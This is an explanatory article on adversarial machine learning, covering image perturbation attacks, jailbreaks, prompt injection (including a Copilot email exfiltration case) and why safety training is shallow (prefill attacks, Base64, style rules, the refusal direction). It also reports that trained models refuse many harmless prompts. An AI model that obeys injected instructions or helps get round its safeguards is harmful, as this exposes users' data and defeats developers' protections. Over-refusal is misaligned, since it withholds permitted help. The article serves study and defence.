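# Adversarial examples and adversarial prompts: how learned systems fail when people try to exploit them

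## What are adversarial examples and adversarial prompts?

Adversarial examples and adversarial prompts are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system fail. An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that an attacker alters so that a model gets it wrong. The change is usually too small to matter to a person. An adversarial prompt is an input that makes a language model do something its developer or user meant to prevent. The field that studies both is called adversarial machine learning.

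In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made faint changes to a single picture. Six commercial AI models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, then described a market scene that the picture did not show. The researchers built the image without querying any of the six models.

In June 2025, the security group Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant that reads a worker's email and documents. An outsider could send an email whose text told the assistant to give away sensitive information, and the recipient did not have to click on anything. Microsoft had patched the flaw in May and knew of no customers who had been affected.

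### Classifiers and language models

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or cats and dogs. A learned classifier uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of hand-written rules. A training procedure tunes the weights on labelled examples until the classifier's answers mostly match the labels. For a new input, the classifier computes a score for every category and returns the category with the highest score. Anyone who has the weights can also compute the gradient of a score, which for an image shows how much a slight change in each pixel would raise or lower that score. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights.

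A language model is a learned function too. It takes in text, computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and writes by adding one piece after another. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and researchers call the result an aligned model. An application combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and any web page or email the model has to process into one sequence of text, which is important for security. Many current models also accept pictures, using a component called an encoder to turn them into numbers that the rest of the model can use. The six models in the market-scene case are of this kind.

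### The formal definition

Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and let c* be its correct class. In the standard definition, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, restate, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of changes of the same length as x, that meets two conditions:

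arg max over c of p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first condition requires that the most probable class for the altered image is no longer the correct one. A more demanding attacker picks the wrong class in advance. The second condition keeps the size of the change within ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. A norm measures this size by turning a list of changes into a single number. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L∞ norm, the usual choice for small test images, is the size of the largest single change.

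Papers often set ε to 8/255. An ordinary digital image stores the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 of the full range. Under the L∞ norm, an ε of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps in either direction, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all the values at once, and even a 32-by-32 image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has 3,072 of them.

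Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the average attack success rate of Nie and colleagues' method on the six commercial models from 47.7% to 81.4%. An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack works. Here it is the share of altered images whose descriptions were close enough to the attacker's chosen scene, as judged by another language model.

In the best-known adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda so that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled it a gibbon. GoogLeNet's confidence was 57.7% in "panda" before the change and 99.3% in "gibbon" after it, according to the figure reprinted in the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*. The change was too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store, as *Adversarial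 Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out. Goodfellow and colleagues found this puzzling, because a difference below the precision of the recording carries no information and should not affect the answer.

Random noise of the same size does far less harm. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports a test in which a classifier got 51% of handwritten digits right under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Deliberate perturbations with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread reduced its accuracy to zero. An adversarial example is a worst case found by deliberate search, so testing a model with random noise gives little idea of how it will fare against one.

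The budget is a convention that attackers outside the laboratory have no reason to follow. Researchers adopted it as a substitute for testing whether a person would see the same thing, which is hard to measure, and because it lets them compare methods on equal terms. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resistance within such a budget as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

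### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every perturbation within the budget. The two can differ greatly. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255.

Evaluators cannot measure robust accuracy directly because each image has too many altered versions to test. With 17 permitted settings for each of 3,072 colour values, the number of versions of one small image has more than 3,700 digits. Evaluators instead run several strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. One successful perturbation proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound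 on robust accuracy. If all the attacks fail on the same 60 images out of 100, the true robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack could lower the measured figure but not raise it.

The tightness of the bound depends on the effort put into the attack. In a static test, the evaluator fixes the inputs before the system or its defence exists. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and revises the attack based on the system's responses. A high score on a static test is weak evidence that the system will withstand an adaptive attack.

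### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Two kinds of adversarial prompt have separate names because they differ in who attacks and who is harmed. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer by writing a prompt that gets past the model's own safeguards to obtain something the developer has tried to withhold. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or banning accounts. In one jailbreak, in February 2023, a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its confidential instructions and its internal codename, "Sydney". Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain, because users then don't have to find a new trick for each question.

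In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model will read while working for the user, as in the Copilot email. Some job applicants have put white text on a résumé's white background, hoping that a recruiter's AI system would read it and rate them highly. The attack is possible because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough to prevent it, because planted instructions can ask for something the model would properly do at the user's request, such as forwarding a document.

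People use the term "prompt injection" in different ways. The programmer Simon Willison popularised it in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack that makes a database run commands hidden in input text. Willison (2024) later complained that people were using it to mean jailbreaking. He defines injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt from its developer, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters in the model itself. By these definitions, a user who types hostile text into an application can also commit an injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, covers direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection separately. Indirect prompt injection is the third-party attack described above, and the term "prompt injection" is most useful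 when it refers only to that attack.

Adversarial prompts have no counterpart to epsilon, for reasons Rando and colleagues explain. With images, the right answer depends on the input. An attacker who replaces a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog has achieved nothing, so the definition has to require that the picture stay nearly the same. A developer who wants a model never to produce harmful text wants this for all inputs, however long or strange, and there is no original prompt to stay close to. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. Evaluators commonly use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, but that model makes mistakes, and an attack can fool it too. A jailbreak success rate is therefore a less reliable measure than an error rate on images, and two such rates are comparable only if the judges and the requests were the same.

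### Threat models

A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Much of the field uses the scheme that Biggio and Roli (2017) set out in *Wild Patterns*. The attacker's goal might be to slip one malicious file past a detector, to make the system useless for everybody, or to extract private information. The application limits what the attacker can change. For example, someone who disguises a computer virus has to leave it able to run.

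Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and can compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only its answers, as an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot does. White-box tests are valuable even where no real attacker has such access, because they come closest to the worst case. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker knows what task the system performs and roughly what data it must have learned from.

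Having only black-box access to a model hinders image attacks only modestly, because attacks often transfer, meaning that an attack built on one model also works on another. Nie and colleagues computed their perturbations on three publicly available encoders and then showed the resulting images to the commercial models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) compared two black-box attackers, one allowed a limited number of queries to the target beforehand and one allowed none. Against GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best success rate was 97% with queries and 93% without. Keeping the weights secret or monitoring for suspicious queries would have done little to stop the attacker who made no queries.

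All these attacks work through the inputs to a trained model. They differ from data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, and from model theft, in which the attacker copies the model.

### From spam filters to language models

The subject is older than the current generation of AI. Biggio and Roli date its first research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters that add up a weight for each word in a message. With a few well-chosen changes, a spam email could get past such a filter and still be readable. Spammers, who had money at stake, misspelled the words that gave them away and added words typical of legitimate email. In 2005 they began putting their text inside images. Once filters could read text in images, spammers obscured it with noise.

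Early work of this kind dealt mostly with simple linear classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to evade support vector machines and neural networks, including detectors of malicious PDF files. Their results gave reason to doubt that more complex models would hold up better. Their attacker had to stay within a maximum distance of the original file, a forerunner of epsilon, and could only add content to a PDF, not remove it. They also described an attacker without access to the detector, who trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that instead.

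In December of the same year, Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". One of their figures shows ordinary photographs that the network classified as ostriches after each was invisibly altered. Many of their altered inputs also fooled other networks, even some trained on entirely separate examples. Research then grew quickly, though Biggio and Roli remark that much of it rediscovered what spam and malware researchers already knew.

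Aligned language models became a main target in 2023. That year, Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that led models to comply with harmful requests when a user appended them. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated prompt injection through outside material against applications built on GPT-4. Attention shifted to language models while the older problem of small, bounded changes to an image's pixels was still open. Rando and colleagues call it a "toy" problem and judged it largely unsolved after more than a decade of work.

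## How does a tiny change to an image fool a classifier?

The effect is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, the kind that early spam filters used. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". The input is a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

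An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, wants to turn a cat into a dog. Lowering a colour value that has a positive weight reduces the score, and so does raising a value that has a negative weight. Each of these changes shifts the score by only about 0.0003. But the attacker can make 3,072 of them, and they all push the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the image's score started at 0.5, it ends at −0.46. With the logistic function, the usual way to convert scores to probabilities, the probability of "cat" falls from 62% to 39%, and the label changes.

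The same arithmetic shows why random noise does so much less. Suppose that every value still moves by the full 8/255, but a coin toss decides whether it goes up or down. About half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. What is left over grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The cat image with a score of 0.5 is still classified as a cat. The deliberate change is about 55 times as strong as the noise, because the ratio is the square root of the number of colour values in the image, here 3,072. The ratio therefore grows with the size of the image. Classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, often take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 colour values and give a ratio of about 388.

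Goodfellow and colleagues put the argument in general form. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, an attacker who can change each input by up to ε can shift the score by as much as εmn. With ε fixed, this shift still grows with n. This accounts for the panda, where each change was no larger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image, because many such changes can add up to a large shift if they all line up with the weights.

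### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network does not have one fixed weight for each pixel. For any particular image, though, an attacker can use the gradient as a stand-in for the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack called the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. J is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The term ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one entry for each colour value, and the sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε gives η, which changes each value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Adding η to x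 produces the adversarial example, and the whole process requires only one gradient computation.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the formula gives exactly the worst change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. At an ε of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large budget, but people can still read the digits after such a change because they are almost pure black and white.

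The formula is only an approximation for a deep network, because the gradient changes as the image does. Even so, one network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that deep networks behave largely linearly, which is one of several competing explanations for why small changes fool them.

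### Projected gradient descent

A single large step can miss, because the direction that was harmful at the starting point may no longer be harmful further along. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

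L is again the loss, xᵗ is the image after t steps, and α is the size of a step. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which moves an image that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one. Under the L∞ norm this just means clipping each colour value. (The attacker is climbing the loss. The name says "descent" because that is the same as descending its negative.)

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of two levels each, with a budget of eight levels out of 255. A red value that starts at 120 and rises at every step reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would bring it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient for that pixel later changes sign, the value can drop to 126, a correction the one-step method cannot make. In practice, the search starts from a random point inside the budget, and careful evaluators repeat it from several.

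Mądry and colleagues tested whether such a search gets stuck in poor solutions by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The experiment supports this conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the runs could have missed rare perturbations that raise the loss much more.

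The extra steps lower measured robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples to make it more resistant, a defence called adversarial training. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An evaluator who used only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

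### Attacking without the weights

Both methods need the gradient, which the owner of a commercial system does not normally give out. An attacker can instead compute the attack on another model and hope that it transfers to the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) that an attacker could build that other model, called a substitute, from the target's answers.

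To attack a classifier of handwritten digits, for instance, the attacker collects ten images of each digit, labels them using the target, and trains a substitute on the labeled images. The substitute is crude at first, but the attacker has its weights and can compute its gradients. The attacker uses the gradients to shift each image in a direction that quickly changes the substitute's output, adds the shifted copies to the collection, and labels those using the target as well. Each round doubles the collection, and the new images help trace the target's decision boundary, the border in the space of possible images where the label changes. After a few rounds, the attacker computes adversarial examples on the substitute and sends them to the target.

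A classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with a substitute model. Attacks using a simpler substitute produced error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), those two attacks took only 800 labelled queries each.

These results are weaker evidence about commercial products than the company names suggest, because the services had trained the models for the researchers' own accounts and nobody else relied on them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that this Google service was meant for customers' own data, unlike Google's ready-made Cloud Vision system. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added that the method suited simple images such as digits, and that nobody had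 yet shown it working on varied photographs.

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack needs no substitute model. It starts from an image that already gets the wrong label, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph. Each step combines a small random move sideways with a small move towards the photograph. The attacker queries the target model after each step and keeps the step only if the label is still wrong. After many thousands of queries, the starting image has become a near copy of the photograph that the target still mislabels. The final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient-based attacks. The researchers also applied the method to two commercial Clarifai models that recognised brands and celebrities.

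The Boundary Attack discards every failed step, although failed steps also carry information about where the boundary lies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses that information. It first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a misclassified image and the original. It then queries the target with a batch of copies of the image at that point, each with a slight random change. Adding up the changes that leave a copy misclassified and subtracting the others gives an estimate of the gradient's direction. The method takes a step in that direction and repeats the halving.

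With 1,000 queries per image, about 70% of the attacks on a CIFAR-10 network produced an adversarial image within 8/255 of the original. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that rate. Google's Cloud Vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so an attacker could have sent 1,000 in about 33 seconds.

Forcing a particular wrong label is much harder than causing any error. Chen and colleagues also attacked an ImageNet classifier with 20,000 queries per image. The median perturbation was under 2/255 when any wrong label would do, but about 23/255, enough for a person to notice, when they had picked the wrong label at random beforehand. A service can also hinder both boundary methods by watching for long runs of nearly identical queries.

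### One perturbation for most images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would work on most images. Their algorithm goes through a collection of photographs one at a time. If the current perturbation does not yet change a photograph's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that does, then projects the result back within the size limit.

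"Universal adversarial perturbations" describes a single perturbation for each of six ImageNet classifiers, built from 10,000 photographs and limited to changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adding it to 50,000 other photographs changed the label for between 77.8% and 93.7% of them, depending on the classifier. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from just 500 photographs still changed more than 30% of the labels, even though 500 photographs cannot cover all 1,000 categories. These percentages include some labels that were wrong to begin with, so they are not quite error rates.

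The perturbations also transferred between networks. The one built for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels on each of the other five networks. An attacker could therefore prepare one pattern in advance and add it to any photograph, without access to the target network or further computation.

### Printed patches

A perturbation too faint for people to see may also be too faint for a camera to record. An attacker who alters a real object also can't control the camera's distance and angle, the lighting or the background. Researchers who attack physical objects therefore use visible changes and look for ones that work on average across many conditions.

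In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be small. They optimised a round sticker, with no limits on its appearance, to make classifiers output "toaster" across many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. The network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests, pasting a picture of a real toaster into photographs was much less effective than pasting in the sticker.

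Brown and colleagues had used VGG16, among other networks, to design the sticker. They also tried the sticker on another developer's phone app, where it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

### The stop-sign experiment

The best-known physical experiment is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), where Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tried to make a classifier read a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They trained the classifier themselves on 17 common US road signs, reaching 91% accuracy. To design the attack, they photographed signs at different distances and angles, added digitally altered copies, and searched for one pattern that worked on all of them. They limited the pattern to a few black and white rectangles that could pass for graffiti, favoured colours that a printer can reproduce, and stuck the printed pieces on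 the sign.

In the stationary test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. They then mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame of the video. The classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of these frames. Without the stickers, it classified the same sign correctly in every frame.

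The test was easier for the attackers than a real road would be, and no car acted on the classifier's output. The attackers had the classifier's weights and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random cropping, the share of pictures classified as a speed limit fell to 70%, though the classifier still misclassified 90% overall. Its confidence was often low, and at one position it assigned 37% to the speed limit and 31% to the stop sign.

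A car also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene before it can read it. A reply from the same year was titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), but Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method could fool a detector too.

### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published sticker attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands. The aim this time was to stop the car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph sign at all. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two public detection models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

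Of the 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, 28 failed completely. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, worked in all three attempts, giving an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Wang and colleagues tested each combination three times, at 5 mph in good light, so the numbers are rough, but the difference is large.

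Part of the explanation is that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. In one test, researchers showed each car a sign for a second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to work throughout the approach. If it works in only half of the frames, the car will detect the sign in the others and the attack fails. The same memory makes an attack with a fake sign easier, because the sign has to fool the detector only once.

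However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one car that the stickers fooled had it. Differences between the public models and the cars' own software probably matter too. For safety, the car that failed is at least as important as the average, since the stickers that fooled it came directly from published research.

### How current vision models fare

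Apart from the car tests, this work dates from 2014 to 2019, and its classifiers are long out of date. But newer models are vulnerable too. In 2026, Nie and colleagues, and separately Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, attacked commercial models using methods developed from the transfer attacks described above.

Some models are much easier to fool than others. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applied PGD to two open models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA lost up to 36 percentage points of accuracy and Llama 3.2 Vision about 10, but LLaVA had started so far ahead that it still gave more correct answers. The attacks in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) had a harder task, because each had to make a model mistake one picture for another, unrelated one. They succeeded more than 45% of the time against Granite-Vision-3.2-2B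 at the larger budgets, but only about 2% of the time against Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision may be robust, or the attack may suit it badly, and only further attacks could show which.

Newer models show some signs of improvement. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used an older research model to alter pictures and their captions, then asked small commercial models whether each pair matched. One established attack succeeded about 69% of the time against GPT-4.1 nano and mini, compared with 33% against GPT-5 nano and 47% against GPT-5 mini. The paper's own attack was stronger, so these figures understate what an attacker could achieve.

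Attacks transfer better between closely related models. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) computed perturbations on one version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. In one test, they succeeded 83.5% of the time against another version of CLIP and 32.0% of the time against a different model, ALBEF. Commercial models are harder targets for the same reason, as *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. Attackers usually address this by computing the perturbation on several public models at once and varying the image during the search, so that the result does not depend on the quirks of one model.

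Attacks transfer more easily to systems built on public components. Many detectors of AI-generated images add a small classifier to a large public vision model that the developer leaves unchanged. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) describes an attack on such detectors by someone who knows the public model but does not have the finished detector. The attack worked nearly as well as PGD with full access to the detector.

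The same perturbations can also disrupt models that control machines, such as OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites an earlier test in which PGD with a budget of 16/255 cut OpenVLA's success rate on a set of simulated tasks from above 95% to below 5%. The attacker had the model's weights and could edit the camera image directly, which gave them much more control than someone using a printed sticker would have.

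## How do adversarial prompts work on language models?

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has little tendency to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the chat version, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and safe, gave none. A jailbreak has to overcome that further training using only the text of a prompt.

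### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They pair harmful requests with written refusals and adjust the weights to make those refusals more probable. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the training loss is a sum over tokens:

loss = −Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request and rₜ is the t-th token of the refusal. The loss falls as the model gives each refusal token a higher probability, given the request and the tokens before it. Most developers then add preference optimisation, which compares answers to the same request and shifts probability from the worse ones to the better ones.

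Neither method gives the model a separate part that checks each request against a list of forbidden subjects. The same weights produce recipes, computer code and refusals, and a refusal is the text that training has made most probable after certain inputs. Developers can put filters around the model, but those are separate programs.

The tendency can be too strong and too weak in the same model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three small open models to refuse, using about 4,000 safety prompts and several training methods. They then tested each model on harmful prompts, most of them disguised, and on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

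| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak prompts | Attack success, StrongREJECT prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to nearly half of the WildJailbreak prompts. It had learned to react more to alarming wording than to harm. Commercial developers use far more data, so their error rates are lower, but they face the same difficulty. OpenAI traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) calls this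 approach brittle when a prompt obscures the intent, and proposes instead training the model on whether its answer is safe.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of why safety training fails. It attributes the failures to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. The researchers used these ideas to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all leading models at the time. Their main test set was 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the companies had already had a chance to train against such requests.

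Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing improbable text. One attack added style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 then complied with eight of the 32 requests (25%), compared with 3% when the researchers asked directly. When they reversed the rules to encourage refusal, it complied with none. The sample is small, but this control shows that the content of the rules mattered and not just the extra text.

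Restricting the format of the answer can also make a model less likely to refuse, even if the prompt never mentions refusing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less when they have to answer a dangerous question with the letter of a multiple-choice option.

Mismatched generalisation arises because a model learns its abilities from a wide variety of text but learns its refusals from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand some inputs that its safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the harmful requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the encoding, and 91% of its responses were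 unclear.

Combining techniques worked best. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4, and for every request at least one of the 28 attacks worked. The researchers also tested the best three attacks on 317 other requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also combines techniques that a model resists one at a time, and reports support for mismatched generalisation.

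Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the test, including some that worked on GPT-4 more than half the time. But it also refused a harmless request placed inside the same role-play, so Anthropic's training had apparently taught it to refuse that style of prompt. Attacks in other styles still succeeded.

Wei and colleagues could see only the models' answers, so their evidence for both causes is indirect. Researchers have since used the weights of open models to study where in the computation a refusal comes from.

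### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions. To test how much of the model's safety depended on those opening words, the researchers made the base model, which had no safety training, start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Ordinary text rarely turns helpful after such an opening, and the base model had already learned this pattern in pretraining.

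Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by changing only the opening. The arithmetic follows from how a model writes. The probability of a harmful response h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose both factors are 0.9 in the base model, so their product is 0.81. If training lowers only the first factor, to 0.001, the product falls to 0.0009 and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But the second factor is still 0.9, so if anything gets the model past its first token, a harmful answer is as likely as it was before the training.

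Qi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They took harmful answers and measured, at each token, how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They then forced the chat model's response to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, which anyone running an open model can do. The model gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time with five forced tokens and 57.0% of the time with forty.

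Safety training mainly affects the opening of a response, even when the developer supplies whole refusals. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training loss. For a token with probability p, the loss pushes the token's score up with a strength of 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. Once the refusal has begun, the base model may already give the next word a probability of 0.9, so the push is only 0.1. Most of the learning therefore happens at the start. The paper proves a version of this for models that are almost certain of each later token. In the two Llama models it measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but only to around 0.5, so the proof describes an idealised case.

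Qi and colleagues also tested whether shallow refusal causes the vulnerability. They trained the chat model further on 256 harmful requests, paired with responses that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were fixed in advance, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The success rate of an automated suffix attack on one set of requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. So shallow refusal explains much of that model's weakness.

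Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that all 50 open models they tested were vulnerable to an attacker who writes the start of the response. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. However, a change in training can alter the depth. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens.

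Depth is only part of the problem. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, the model could go on to complete the harmful answer, even after many tokens of refusing. A model tends to continue the text before it, wherever the harmful text begins.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

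r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of activations. If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), then r would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. Removing the direction would mean setting that number to zero for every token and leaving the other unchanged. In a real model r has thousands of numbers, but the operation is the same.

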